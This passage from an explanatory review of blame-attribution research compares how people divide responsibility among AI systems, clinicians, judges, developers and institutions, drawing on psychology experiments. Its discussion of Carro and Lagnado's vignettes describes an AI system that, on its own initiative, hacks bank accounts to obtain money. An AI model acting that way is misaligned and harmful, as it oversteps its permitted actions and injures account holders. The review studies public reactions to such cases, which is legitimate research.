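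AI has a different role when it deals with patients directly. Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado (2025), in *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, studied this using a scenario in which a clinician recommends a mental health service to a patient, who uses it and harms herself a few hours later. The service is either a chatbot developed by a company's founder or a telephone helpline whose founder trains the staff. In different versions, the chatbot or helpline worker was caring, followed a script or was cold. The 298 participants rated the clinician, the founder and the chatbot or helpline worker from 0 to 100 on how far each had caused the outcome, deserved blame and could have foreseen it.

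When a human helpline worker was cold, participants blamed the worker far more than the founder or the clinician. When a chatbot was equally cold, they blamed the chatbot, its founder and the clinician to a similar degree. The chatbot got about as much blame as the human worker, but the founder and clinician got more blame in the chatbot case than in the human one. One participant wrote that the chatbot's founder "should have trained the software better before playing with people's lives".

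Participants also thought that the founder was better able than the chatbot to foresee the harm when the chatbot was cold or followed a script. That is a sensible reason to blame the founder, since a company can test how its chatbot responds to a desperate person before releasing it. A trainer has less control over how a helpline worker behaves on a particular night. The result is less comfortable for a clinician who recommends an app, because they have no control over what it writes and usually can't test it.

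Qiao and colleagues had about 50 participants in each version, so they could have missed moderate differences in how much participants blamed the chatbot, the founder and the clinician. The case resembles real ones, though. Qiao and colleagues describe Wysa, a mental health app that Britain's National Health Service recommended. In 2018 a BBC investigation found that Wysa and similar apps often gave inappropriate replies and ignored clear signs of distress.

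### Why patients want a named doctor

Interviews with patients help explain why the doctor gets so much of the responsibility. *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, a review of such research, reports that patients do not know whether a developer, a hospital or a clinician would answer for an AI error, and that this makes them distrust the technology. One patient said, "The AI is not responsible; that's just a tool," and believed that the doctor always has a responsibility to keep checking, because the patient is "his responsibility".

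That patient is describing a duty of care more than blame. A named doctor has agreed to look after the patient and is supposed to notice problems, ideally before they cause harm. A hospital can pay compensation and a developer can correct its software, but usually neither has met the patient. Another patient in the review wanted to know what an AI system was observing and to correct it if it was wrong. To do so, patients need to reach someone who understands their case and has the authority to change the record.

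Kim, one of the researchers behind the hospital experiments, offers another reason. He told Cambridge Judge Business School that people tend to see their illness as unique and doubt that AI can diagnose it. They may then think a hospital that relied on AI treated them like an average patient. In a separate study Kim co-authored, people who believed they were describing symptoms to an AI chatbot gave poorer descriptions than people who believed they were writing to a doctor. Patients who distrust AI could therefore get worse advice from it because they tell it less.

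Interviews show how some patients reason but don't measure how many others agree. A doctor's name on a report gives patients what they want only if the doctor has studied the scan. A patient who sees the signature will probably assume the doctor did so and direct any complaint to the doctor, even if the hospital allowed only a few seconds for each image.

### One missed tumour, four arrangements

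A woman with a persistent cough has a chest scan. It shows a small tumour that a careful radiologist would find, but her lungs are reported as normal. Eight months later the cancer has spread. No experiment has tested a single case like hers under every arrangement of radiologist and AI, but the results above suggest whom people would blame in each.

If *AI alone* reported the scan as normal, people would probably direct most of their anger at the hospital and some at the developer. Choi and colleagues' participants gave the hospital some of its highest ratings when no doctor was involved. That anger is largely fair, unless the hospital had tested the software carefully and the miss was rare.

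Now suppose that *a radiologist checks the AI's report briefly*. Her quota of 40 reports an hour gives her 90 seconds for each, and she signs this one, which says "normal". Her signature is unlikely to help the hospital, since limited oversight did not lower its ratings. But it puts her at risk, because half of the participants in the 2025 brain bleed experiment sided against a radiologist who had missed the same thing as the AI. People who do not know about the quota may think she was careless and blame her for the result of a staffing decision, which would make her a moral crumple zone.

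In the case of *a radiologist and AI in exchange*, the radiologist reads the scan herself, writes down her opinion, compares it with the software's and rechecks any disagreements. Both miss the tumour. The hospital can expect the same reaction as if she had worked without AI. It is unclear how people would judge her, because nobody has tested whether a double reading protects a radiologist from blame when the AI also misses the problem. She had the time, information and authority to get it right, so she deserves more blame than the radiologist with the quota, even if her careful procedure makes a better impression.

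Finally, suppose that *the radiologist overrules a correct AI*. The software marks the tumour, but she decides that it is an old scar, which puts her in the worst position of all. Judging by the brain bleed experiment, about three in four people would side against her if she had looked only once, and about half if she had also read the scan before seeing the mark. The developer deserves little blame, since its product worked. Whether it is fair to blame her depends on facts that short case descriptions usually leave out, such as how often the software marks a scar by mistake. If it rarely does, she needed a good reason to ignore the mark. If it does so several times a day, her colleagues might well have dismissed the mark too, and it would be fairer to judge her by what she could see on the scan.

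## Do higher moral stakes change who is blamed?

When no AI is involved, people tend to blame someone a little more if the harm is worse. There is no good evidence that worse harm also shifts blame between the software and the human. The one experiment that directly tested for such a shift found none, but it was about bank loans.

Total blame and the division of blame can change separately. The invented ratings in this table show how much people might blame a doctor and a piece of software, each from 0 to 100, for missing something on a scan.

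| Case | Doctor | Software | Total | Doctor's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | 50 | 30 | 80 | 62.5% |
| High stakes, more blame for both | 75 | 45 | 120 | 62.5% |
| High stakes, blame moves to the doctor | 65 | 15 | 80 | 81% |

Researchers who ask only about the doctor would see a rise in both high-stakes rows and could not tell the two rows apart. If they ask only how to divide the blame, they would see no change in the middle row, even though both ratings are 50% higher.

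### Severity when no AI is involved

Elaine Walster (1966) began this line of research with *Assignment of Responsibility for an Accident*. Students heard about a man whose parked car had rolled down a hill. The damage ranged from slight to severe, and the students held him more responsible when it was severe. But Kelly Shaver (1970) failed to reproduce the result, and Kanekar and Pinto (1990) found that people assigned less responsibility for a more serious incident. Jennifer Robbennolt (2000) pooled the research in *Outcome Severity and Judgments of "Responsibility"* and found that people assigned slightly more responsibility, on average, when the outcome was more severe.

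In some studies, the outcome of an action greatly changes how people judge it. Martin and Cushman (2016) told participants about a driver who steers through a pile of leaves. When two children were hiding in the pile and died, 94% of participants wanted to punish her, typically with one to three years in prison. When the pile hid only large sticks, 85% wanted no punishment, although she had done the same thing. Nobes (2023) cites many studies with similar outcome effects and finds the pattern puzzling. In one vignette, participants blamed a man more when another character turned out to be an innocent family friend, though nothing else in the story had changed.

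The leaf-pile experiment is about punishment, and it compares two deaths with no harm. Most of the AI cases in courts and hospitals involve smaller differences in outcome. *Investigators are human too* (Lea, Budworth and colleagues, 2025) is closer to these cases. It used three fictional hospital incidents, involving a fall, an X-ray and a wrong dose. Each of the 212 participants read all three, along with the findings of an investigation. One incident ended in little or no harm, one in severe harm and one in death, and the researchers varied which ending went with which incident.

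| Judgement | Little or no harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff were responsible (1–5) | 2.99 | 3.16 | 3.25 |
| The incident was avoidable (1–5) | 4.02 | 3.98 | 3.98 |
| Investigating is important (1–5) | 4.09 | 4.48 | 4.73 |
| Punitive recommendations chosen | 42 | 45 | 67 |

A death raised the staff's responsibility rating by 0.26 points, or 6.5% of the scale. It raised the number of punitive recommendations by about 60%, though even then only 8% of all recommendations were punitive. People may therefore react more to severity when deciding what should happen to someone than when deciding how responsible that person was.

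Who was judging affected the staff's responsibility ratings more than three times as much as whether the incident ended in a death. Members of the public gave the staff an average rating of 3.67, while clinicians with expertise in patient safety gave 2.82. This difference is less certain than the effect of a death, because participants chose to answer an advert on Twitter and only 30 of them were clinical experts.

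### Why people might blame more for worse harm

Walster's explanation is now called *defensive attribution*. If a terrible accident was bad luck, it could happen to anyone, including the person reading about it. Blaming someone makes the accident seem preventable, and the worse the accident, the more people want that reassurance. Shaver proposed a different defensive motive. Readers who can imagine making the same mistake as someone else blame that person less, because they would not want others to blame them.

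Lea and colleagues' results give each account some support. Participants rated the staff's responsibility half a point higher if they or a close relative had been the victim of a safety incident. These participants had the most reason to want such incidents to be preventable. Healthcare workers were more lenient than the public, as Shaver would expect. But workers who had been involved in an incident were not measurably more lenient than other workers, even though they should have found it easiest to put themselves in the staff's place.

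Hindsight is a simpler explanation. Once people know that a harm occurred, they overestimate how easily someone could have foreseen it, so they think the person took a bigger risk. This could explain some of the leaf-pile result, since a reader who knows about the children may feel that the driver should have thought of them. It fits the hospital incidents less well, because participants considered them equally avoidable whatever the outcome but still held the staff more responsible when the patient died.

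Severity also has less influence when people know more about what the person did. In an American mock trial based on a real case, a truck driver lost control in a construction zone, and his front axle came loose and flew into an oncoming vehicle. How he had driven strongly affected whether jurors found him liable, while the severity of the other motorist's injuries had a smaller effect.

Harm to more people does not always bring more blame. TUC's *multiple killers face lower penalties* reports research by Loran Nordgren and Mary McDonnell on 136 American cases in which juries had found people from companies guilty of negligently exposing the public to asbestos, lead paint or toxic mould. Those who had harmed more people tended to receive lower penalties. The researchers found the same pattern in laboratory experiments, which suggests that better lawyers in the largest cases are not the whole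 explanation. This matters for AI because a single fault can affect thousands of people. The algorithm that used cost as a measure of illness disadvantaged far more patients than any one careless doctor could, but the public may still react more strongly to harm to one named patient.

### Is the extra blame fair?

These experiments mostly varied the outcome of a decision rather than its moral stakes, meaning what the decision could do to a person. In Lea and colleagues' study, the wrong dose was equally dangerous whether or not it harmed the patient. Participants held the staff more responsible when the patient was harmed, which was a matter of luck, and Lea and colleagues reasonably treat this difference as a bias.

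Stakes known in advance are different, because they are a reason to take more care. Suppose a radiologist spends ten seconds on an X-ray of a possibly broken finger and ten seconds on a scan for lung cancer. She has been more careless with the cancer scan, even if both patients turn out to be healthy. A judge should likewise spend longer on a decision that could jail someone for six months than on one that could jail them overnight. If people blame the judge more for rushing the six-month decision, they are holding her to a duty she could have met.

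When a case ends terribly, readers usually learn both that a lot was at stake and that the worst happened. Most experiments give no way to separate readers' reactions to the stakes from their reactions to the outcome.

### Lending teams with and without AI

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested whether people divide responsibility differently when one of two teammates is an AI system. In four studies, a bank employee assessed loan applications with either an AI system or a human colleague. After something went wrong, an audit found the team responsible without naming either member. Participants then used a slider to divide responsibility between the two. In the table, 100 means the employee is fully responsible and 0 means the teammate is. Participants imagined being the employee in some versions and judged someone else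 in others.

| Study | People | What went wrong | Employee is | Teammate is AI | Teammate is human | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Discriminatory loan limits | Participant | 47.81 | 40.81 | 7.00 |
| 2, high harm | 602 in both versions | Falsified client finances | Someone else | 64.59 | 51.42 | 13.17 |
| 2, low harm | | Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 64.96 | 53.83 | 11.13 |
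| 3 | 296 | Loans clients could not repay | Participant | 58.85 | 48.49 | 10.36 |
| 4, other's view | 601 in both versions | Discriminatory loan limits | Someone else | 64.10 | 55.08 | 9.02 |
| 4, own view | | Discriminatory loan limits | Participant | 55.64 | 45.30 | 10.34 |

In every comparison, participants assigned the employee more of the responsibility when the teammate was AI than when it was a person. In Study 4, participants assigned themselves about 9 points less responsibility than they assigned others, but they still took more when they worked with AI than with a colleague. The effect in Study 1 was small (*d* = 0.24), and participants in that study put slightly more responsibility on the AI than on themselves.

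Nyilasy and colleagues think the employee is given more responsibility when paired with AI because of *perceived autonomy*, which is how far an observer thinks an actor was free to choose otherwise. In Study 2, participants used six more sliders to rate which teammate had more freedom and independence in doing the work. The employee scored about 71 out of 100 when paired with AI and 53 when paired with a colleague. The researchers estimate that perceived autonomy accounts for 44% of the effect, or 5.33 of the 12.15 points by which AI raised the employee's share on average. That estimate is less secure than the main effect because participants answered the autonomy questions after dividing the responsibility, on the same kind of slider, and may have wanted their answers to agree.

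Studies 3 and 4 tested other explanations. Participants in Study 3 felt about equally threatened by an AI system and a colleague, which suggests that people don't accept responsibility because working with AI makes them feel less valuable. Study 4 tested whether people hold the human responsible because AI seems to have less of a mind. Participants rated the AI's mental abilities about 1 to 1.4 points lower than the colleague's on a 7-point scale, but those ratings did not predict how they divided responsibility.

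Nyilasy and colleagues consider an even split the correct answer because the story gave no reason to single out either teammate. That is debatable. Porter and colleagues hold that software cannot deserve blame at all, and someone who moves the slider towards the human may be applying that principle. This was more likely in Studies 2 to 4, where one of the three questions was who should take most of the punishment. Punishing software makes little sense, so this question alone could pull the average towards the human. The gap was smallest in Study 1, where participants judged only responsibility.

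The averages also do not show that people disagreed much more about where responsibility belonged when a team included AI. In the high-harm version of Study 2, the standard deviation was 22.68 points for teams with AI and 10.79 for human pairs, which most people rated near the middle of the scale.

### Did the level of harm matter?

Of the four studies, only Study 2 varied the harm. In the high-harm version, the team falsified a client's financial information, and the client received a loan too large to repay and fell into hardship. In the low-harm version, the team put the wrong file numbers on applications, and another team had to do extra work to correct them.

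Greater harm hardly changed the employee's share when the teammate was AI:

64.59 − 64.96 = −0.37

The paper's summary table gives the high-harm score as 65.59, which would make the change +0.63, but only 64.59 fits the average effect of 12.15 points reported in the text. With either score, the change is less than one point out of 100.

AI raised the employee's share by 13.17 points under high harm and 11.13 points under low harm. Nyilasy and colleagues found that this 2.04-point difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.502), and they conclude that the effect holds across levels of harm.

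The experiment found no reliable difference between the gaps, but there may still be one. Judging by the spread of answers and the size of the groups, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −4 to +8 points. At the top of that range, serious harm would make AI's effect on the human's share much larger. The experiment therefore rules out a dramatic shift of blame between these two errors, but not a moderate one.

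The slider cannot show whether serious harm raised the total amount of blame, because the two teammates' shares always add up to 100. If participants were mildly annoyed with both teammates over the file numbers and furious with both over the falsified records, the scores could be identical. In the invented ratings at the start, the slider would read 62.5 in the first two rows. The results therefore do not contradict Walster or Lea and colleagues, who measured how much responsibility people assigned rather than how they divided it.

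*Perceived freedom, accident severity and empathic value as determinants of the attribution* reports an experiment that avoided this problem, though it did not involve AI. Its 192 participants read detailed accounts of an accident and rated several possible culprits separately. They held the perpetrator more responsible when the accident was severe, and also when the perpetrator seemed freer to act. They did not hold the perpetrator more responsible when the victim was a human rather than a dog, although the researchers had expected them to. Severity and freedom can therefore each matter independently, which a slider that only divides responsibility would not have shown.

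The two versions of Study 2 also differed in implied dishonesty, because falsifying records suggests deceit while writing down the wrong number is an ordinary slip. Participants might have thought that only a human could have a motive to falsify anything, or they might have suspected the software of inventing figures, as some AI tools do. If those thoughts shifted blame in opposite directions, they could have hidden an effect of harm. To test severity alone, the researchers could have used the wrong file number in both versions and varied whether it delayed a letter or caused a family to lose their home.

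Finally, the worst outcome in these stories was debt, not the loss of liberty or life, and the employee did not owe the client the kind of duty a judge owes a defendant. Nyilasy and colleagues list health care and policing among the areas where others still need to test the effect. They did not register their studies in advance, so an independent replication would be valuable even for lending.

### When the outcome is good instead of bad

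*Intelligence brings responsibility* compares good and bad outcomes in experiments where a human drives with or without an active AI assistant. When the assistant was active, people held it far more responsible for a good outcome than for a bad one (*d* = 1.64), but held the driver about equally responsible for both (*d* = 0.05). When the assistant was inactive, the outcome hardly affected how responsible people held it, and they held the driver somewhat less responsible for a bad outcome than for a good one (*d* = 0.44).

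An outcome can therefore change how responsible people think the AI is without changing how responsible they think the human is. The direction of this change is surprising if "responsible" means "to blame", but the word also covers credit, and participants may have been crediting the assistant with helping to avoid an accident.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a replication of a 1988 experiment by Baron and Hershey, reports a similar result for medical decisions made without AI. People held decision-makers more responsible for successes than for failures. The researchers were somewhat surprised, since other studies had found that people hold drivers more responsible for severe accidents than for mild ones. The findings are compatible if people readily give credit for success but still assign more blame for severe harm than for mild harm.

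None of this shows what would happen if a bad outcome became worse. Comparing good outcomes with bad ones tells us little about, for example, whether people would divide blame differently if a driver hit a child rather than a fence.

### Objecting to AI before anything goes wrong

People's objections to AI in moral decisions are much better documented than the effect of stakes on blame. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies on driving, legal, medical and military decisions. Dinerstein's *Moral Judgments Are Better Left To Humans Not Machines* describes the medical case as an operation to correct paralysis with a 5% risk of death, and the military case as a drone attack that would injure or kill civilians. Participants did not want machines to make these decisions, even when they turned out well.

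People's objection to machines making moral decisions was linked to the belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel. Bigman and Gray had expected this because people hold strong moral convictions and base moral decisions on emotion. They also tested ways of making AI more acceptable, including limiting it to giving advice.

*From Assistance to Autonomy*, the 2026 plan for an experiment on facial surgery, cites reviews that found aversion to AI strongest when a decision is consequential or subjective, or concerns the body. People's views also depended on how visible the software's errors were and how much control a human kept. Myers and Everett studied 2,604 people for *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, and concluded that people distrust AI advisers partly because of the kind of advice they expect from them. A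 utilitarian adviser recommends whatever produces the most good overall, even at the expense of one person, who could be the patient.

The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* describes a study by Laakasuo which suggests that people may find it more acceptable for a robot than for a human to disobey in order to respect a patient's autonomy. A general dislike of machines could not explain that result. People seem to care about what is done to the patient as well as whether a machine does it.

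These objections may not predict whom people blame later. In a study by Nyilasy and colleagues, participants gave the human a larger share of the blame when the teammate was AI. The researchers present the opposite as the obvious prediction, since someone who never wanted AI in the operating theatre might be expected to blame it when the patient dies.

People who object to AI may blame whoever chose to use it, such as the hospital that bought it. Consistent with this, participants in Choi and colleagues' study judged the hospital more harshly when AI had acted alone than when a doctor had.

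The belief that machines cannot think or feel is a reason to keep AI away from decisions about life and liberty, as Susienka argues. It is also a reason not to blame AI afterwards, because something that cannot understand harm cannot be careless about it. Someone who holds this belief could consistently oppose AI judges and feel no anger at the software that jailed an innocent man. It is uncertain whether many people reason this way, because Nyilasy and colleagues found that perceptions of mind did not predict how people divided responsibility.

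The situations also differ, because Bigman and Gray asked participants about machines making decisions, whereas most of the blame experiments keep a human in charge. People may strongly dislike an AI judge and see nothing wrong with a risk score, so we can infer little from their opinion of AI judges about whom they would blame for an error involving a risk score.

### An experiment that could answer the question

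No published experiment appears to vary the stakes within a single court or clinical case while also varying whether AI took part. None appears to compare the blame for similar errors in a courtroom and a hospital. In Liu and Li's court experiment, every version ended badly, and the researchers note that judgements might differ for good or mixed outcomes. Ozer and colleagues' versions all ended in the same death. Lima and colleagues varied whether the defendant went to jail, but that changed who was at risk as well as how much they stood to lose.

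A better experiment would start with one error. An adviser preparing a bail hearing attributes another man's convictions to the defendant and recommends detention. The file shows two different dates of birth. The judge has ten minutes to read it, is free to reject the advice, and follows it. Everyone reads this much, and the researchers then vary three things:

- The adviser is either an AI system or a human assistant.
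- The order would hold the defendant either for one night or for six months, and the judge knows which.
- Someone notices the mistake either within the hour, before the defendant reaches the jail, or only when the full period is over.

This gives eight versions, with the human assistant as a comparison for the AI. Varying when the mistake is discovered separates the effect of the stakes from the effect of the outcome. If people blame the judge more in the six-month case even when someone catches the mistake within the hour, they are reacting to her greater duty of care. If they blame her more only when the defendant serves the six months, they are reacting to the outcome.

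The clinical case would have the same structure. An adviser overlooks a mark on a scan, and a doctor with ten minutes and full authority agrees that nothing is wrong. The versions would differ in whether the doctor knows the scan is checking for a harmless cyst or for a cancer, and in whether a colleague spots the mark the same day or months later. The size and visibility of the mark would have to stay the same, or participants might blame the doctor more because the mistake was easier to avoid.

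Participants should rate each party's blame separately, as in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023). In that study's vignette, a technology firm's AI system rejects a job applicant called Taylor, either for lack of experience or because she is a woman. Participants rated the blame of the AI system, its developer and the firm from 0 to 6, and also how harmful and how morally wrong the decision was. With separate ratings, the judge, the adviser, the court and the developer could all receive more blame as the stakes rise. Researchers could then calculate the judge's share from the ratings, whereas they could not recover the ratings from a slider that only divides blame into shares. They could also ask participants a few weeks earlier whether courts should use AI at all, to test whether the people who object most assign blame differently.

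Such an experiment needs many participants because it looks for a difference between two differences. Let SD be the typical spread of answers and δ the smallest shift worth detecting. For an 80% chance of finding a shift of that size at the usual threshold of significance, the total number of participants is about

N = (2.8 × 4 × SD / δ)²

With a spread of 20 points and a shift of 5 points on a 100-point scale, N is about 2,000. That is more than three times the number of participants in Nyilasy and colleagues' Study 2. By the same formula, that study could reliably detect only shifts of about 8.4 points or more. Testing whether the shift is 5 points larger in courts than in hospitals would take about 8,000 people.

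Even if people assigned blame differently in courts and hospitals, the reason would be hard to identify, because the two settings differ in the right at issue, the decider's duty and much else. Psychiatric care offers a way to isolate the effect of the right. A study could compare two patients who each spend an unnecessary week on the same ward because of the same mistaken risk score, one who agreed to stay and one held by law. The harm would be similar and the doctor would owe care to both, but only the patient held by law would have lost her liberty. If people blamed the doctor more in her case, or were less willing to blame the software, the loss of liberty would be the most likely reason.

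## Why does AI lower the human's blame in some studies and raise it in others?

In Liu and Li's court experiment, participants held the human reviewer less responsible as AI took over more of the work. Nyilasy and colleagues found nearly the opposite in lending, where a bank employee got a larger share of the blame when their teammate was an AI than when it was a human. Much of this conflict comes from how the researchers measured blame and what they compared the human with. But part of it is real, because AI can lower a person's blame by taking away their chance to prevent an error, or raise it by giving them a warning that they ignore.

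### The Path Model of Blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, describe what people consider before they blame someone. Their *Path Model of Blame* starts when a person notices an event that violates a norm, such as the needless jailing of a defendant. The person then considers up to four questions:

1. *Causation.* Did a person or group cause the event? If not, people may feel angry or sad, but they have nobody to blame.
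2. *Intention.* Did the agent do it on purpose? If so, people skip the remaining questions and consider the agent's reasons. A good justification reduces blame and a selfish motive increases it.
3. *Obligation.* If the event was unintentional, should the agent have prevented it? A job or a relationship can create that duty.
4. *Capacity.* Could the agent have prevented it? This means being able both to foresee the event and to stop it.

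Suppose a defendant's risk score wrongly includes another man's convictions, a judge accepts the software's advice to detain him, and he spends six months in jail. In one court, the judge has the whole file, half an hour to read it, and can reject the score. In another, the judge sees only the score, and a court rule requires her to follow it.

| Question | Judge who can inspect the score | Judge who cannot |
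|---|---|---|
| Did she cause the jailing? | Yes, she signed the order | Yes, she signed the order |
| Did she intend the mistake? | No | No |
| Should she have prevented it? | Yes, her office requires it | Yes, her office requires it |
| Could she have prevented it? | Yes, the file shows two dates of birth | No |
| Predicted blame | High | Low |

Each judge meant to detain the defendant, but neither meant to jail a man for someone else's crimes, so the mistake counts as unintentional under the model. The two judges differ only in capacity. People might still assign some blame to the judge who cannot inspect the score if they think she should have protested against the rule, which she could have done.

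Under the model, AI can therefore raise or lower a person's blame. When AI did most of the analysis in Liu and Li's experiment, the reviewer had little opportunity to catch the error, which reduced the reviewer's capacity. In the brain bleed experiment, the software's correct flag increased the radiologist's capacity by giving her information she would not otherwise have had. The flag may also have strengthened her obligation, since Malle and colleagues note that knowing about a risk can create a duty to take special care.

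The evidence for the four questions is uneven. Malle and colleagues found few direct tests of obligation, because most vignettes describe someone who obviously had a duty to prevent the harm. They cite work by Hamilton in which people blamed those higher in a hierarchy more for bad outcomes, which suggests that a judge would get more blame than a clerk for the same oversight. They found more support for capacity, but Mandel (2009) reports an exception in *Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm*. People's ratings of how far an actor had caused the harm predicted blame, but their ratings of how controllable or foreseeable the harm was did not.

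The order of the questions is also open to dispute. In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, Spellman replied to Malle and colleagues that blame may be a repeated process that runs in both directions. Someone who is furious about the six months in jail might first blame the judge and then decide that she could have done more. So an experiment can't show which judgement came first just by finding that people who see less control also assign less blame.

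### Autonomy and control

Nyilasy and colleagues explain their results by perceived autonomy, while Liu and Li point to perceived control, meaning how much power a person seems to have over the result. The two usually go together, but not always. A judge who may reject any score but can't see the data behind it has plenty of autonomy but little control over whether her decision is right. A law clerk who edits every line of an order but must follow the judge's instructions has plenty of control over the result but little autonomy.

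The two explanations are compatible because they involve different comparisons. People can blame a judge more than the software she uses because she seems freer than it, and still blame her less than a colleague who assessed all the evidence without AI, because she seems less in control than that colleague.

The last four of five recent experiments compared different levels of autonomy. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American participants about an AI system that hacks bank accounts after an exchange with a user. In the second experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions of this scenario and rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100.

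| Version | User's blame | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 |
| User asks for money, and the AI decides to hack the bank | 50 | 74 |
| AI decides by itself to seek money and to hack the bank | 49 | 73 |

The user's blame fell by 37 points once the AI chose how to get the money, and did not fall further when the AI also chose the goal. The drop could reflect the AI's autonomy or the user's intention, because the user ordered a crime only in the first version. The Path Model would predict a large drop from that difference in intention alone.

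The third experiment gives better evidence because Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. Participants gave a human who hacked the bank on an AI's orders a blame rating of about 87, whereas they had given an AI that followed the same order from a human only 47. Since the instruction and the act were the same, participants probably thought that the human could have refused. This is Carro and Lagnado's interpretation, as they did not ask about perceived control. The experiments also provide little evidence about reviewers, because Henry Brown never had a chance to check what the AI was about to do.

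### Seeing a mind in the software

*Mind perception* means seeing something as able to think or feel. Psychologists usually divide it into agency, such as planning and acting on purpose, and experience, such as having emotions. If people see more of a mind in an AI system, they may find it more suitable to blame, and so blame the humans less.

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested whether people blame an AI more when they see it as having more of a mind. The stories were based on real incidents, including photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas and an algorithm that put senior staff ahead of frontline doctors for Covid vaccines. In the first of three studies, 180 people divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government, and gave the AI less than 8% on average. For each extra point they gave the AI on a 7-point scale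 of perceived mind, participants assigned it about 4 percentage points more of the responsibility and the company about 3 fewer.

This was only a correlation, so in the second study Joo changed how human the AI seemed. Some of the 163 participants read about an AI called Tay, "a tall 30-year-old male" who likes coffee and has a dog, while others read about an AI without a name or hobbies. All of them rated each party's fault separately from 1 to 7. The human-like description raised the AI's average from 2.36 to 3.03. It did not lower any other party's average, and the company's rose from 5.63 to 6.04, although that rise could be due to chance.

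In the third study, 101 people again divided up 100%. When the AI was described as human-like, its share rose from 5.8% to 10.2% and the company's fell from 29.5% to 23.2%. Joo describes this as an early sign that companies could use AI as a scapegoat.

The evidence for scapegoating is thin. Joo used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the expected direction, and even then the company's result was barely significant (*p* = 0.045). A two-tailed test would give about 0.09. Joo had not predicted which party would benefit, so a one-tailed test is hard to justify for the company. The company's share of the blame also fell by more than the AI's rose, so some of that blame may have shifted to the programmer.

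None of Joo's stories features a judge or doctor who could have checked the output, so they can't show that a chatty, humanlike program would protect its user from blame. In Nyilasy and colleagues' lending experiment, mind perception did not predict how people divided responsibility between the employee and the AI. Mind perception may help explain how much people blame the software, but there is little sign that it explains how much they blame the person using it.

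### Dividing blame or rating it

Joo's company lost blame only when participants had to divide a fixed total. This is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose people rate a judge's blame at 5 on a scale from 0 to 7 when she decides alone. Her share of the blame is 100%. Now add an AI adviser that they rate at 3, while still rating the judge at 5:

judge's share = 5 / (5 + 3) = 62.5%

A researcher who asked people to divide up the blame would report that AI had relieved the judge of more than a third of it, while one who asked for separate ratings would report that AI had made no difference to the judge's blame. Both would be correct, but only the separate ratings measure how harshly people judge her.

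The two measures moved in opposite directions in Joo's second study. When the AI seemed more human, the company's own rating rose, but its share of all the fault fell from 31.3% to 30.7% (after subtracting 1 from each average so that "not at all" counts as zero). That drop is far smaller than the 6-point drop in the third study, so arithmetic does not explain the whole difference between the two studies.

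People may also shift blame without being told to. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies of humans and autonomous machines in driving, medicine and military decisions. In the third, greater blame for one agent reduced blame for the other, whether that agent was a human or a machine.

Carro and Lagnado found a similar pattern with separate ratings. Participants judged the user less harshly when the story included a developer who had skipped safety tests. In another experiment, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user who had only asked for money received a blame rating of 28, compared with 50 when the AI was a single system. Participants may have felt that the user was less responsible because there were more possible culprits.

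Carro and Lagnado recruited the groups in these comparisons separately, with average ages of about 45 and 38, so the groups may have differed in other ways too. Adding suspects also does not always lower the user's blame. When he had ordered the crime, his blame was 93 in the experiment that split the AI in two and 87 in the earlier one. Similarly, a judge who deliberately jailed someone she knew to be harmless would presumably not be blamed much less because many companies had supplied the software.

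### Compared with a partner, a plain tool or nobody

A claim that AI raises or lowers a person's blame is incomplete without a comparison. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an older set of experiments on shared driving, shows how much the comparison matters. It surveyed Americans in 2017 about cars with a main driver and a standby driver, either of which could be a human or a machine. In the relevant cases, the main driver fails to steer away from a pedestrian, the standby driver fails to intervene, and the pedestrian dies. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal role in the death from 0 to 100, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

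The last column of the table turns those separate ratings into shares.

| Who is driving | Human main driver | Other party | Human's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone (Study 2) | 75.7 | 36.3 (car or its maker) | 68% |
| Human, with a machine on standby (Study 2) | 72.8 | 48.5 | 60% |
| Human, with a machine on standby (Study 1) | 77.7 | 53.5 | 59% |
| Human, with another human on standby (Study 1) | 73.5 | 74.0 | 50% |

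The human's rating hardly changes from row to row. But having a machine on standby lowers the human's share of the blame from 68% to 60% compared with driving alone, and raises it from 50% to 59% compared with having a human on standby. The same arrangement could therefore support a headline that AI reduces drivers' blame or one that AI increases it.

The clinical study by Krügel and colleagues shows the same thing. Participants held the treating doctor about equally responsible whether the adviser was an AI or a human colleague, but they held the AI much less responsible than the colleague. The doctor's share of the combined responsibility was therefore 75% with the AI and 59% with the colleague.

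This suggests that the employee's larger share in Nyilasy and colleagues' lending results may mean only that people blamed the AI less than they would have blamed a colleague, not that they were angrier with the employee. The study's slider can't distinguish these explanations, but the driving and clinical results make the first plausible.

Awad and colleagues ruled out perceived competence as the reason the machine was blamed less, since participants considered human and machine drivers equally competent. Participants were not lenient towards machines in general, either. When only the standby driver made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian whom the main driver would have missed, they gave a machine a blame score of 84 and a human 87. A fully self-driving car that failed to avoid a pedestrian scored 76, well above the 49 to 60 for a machine in the same study that shared the driving with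 a human who also made a mistake.

The software may therefore get less blame mainly when a human is also at fault. That could explain why Lima and colleagues' participants, who had no chance to blame the judge, blamed an AI bail adviser as much as a human one.

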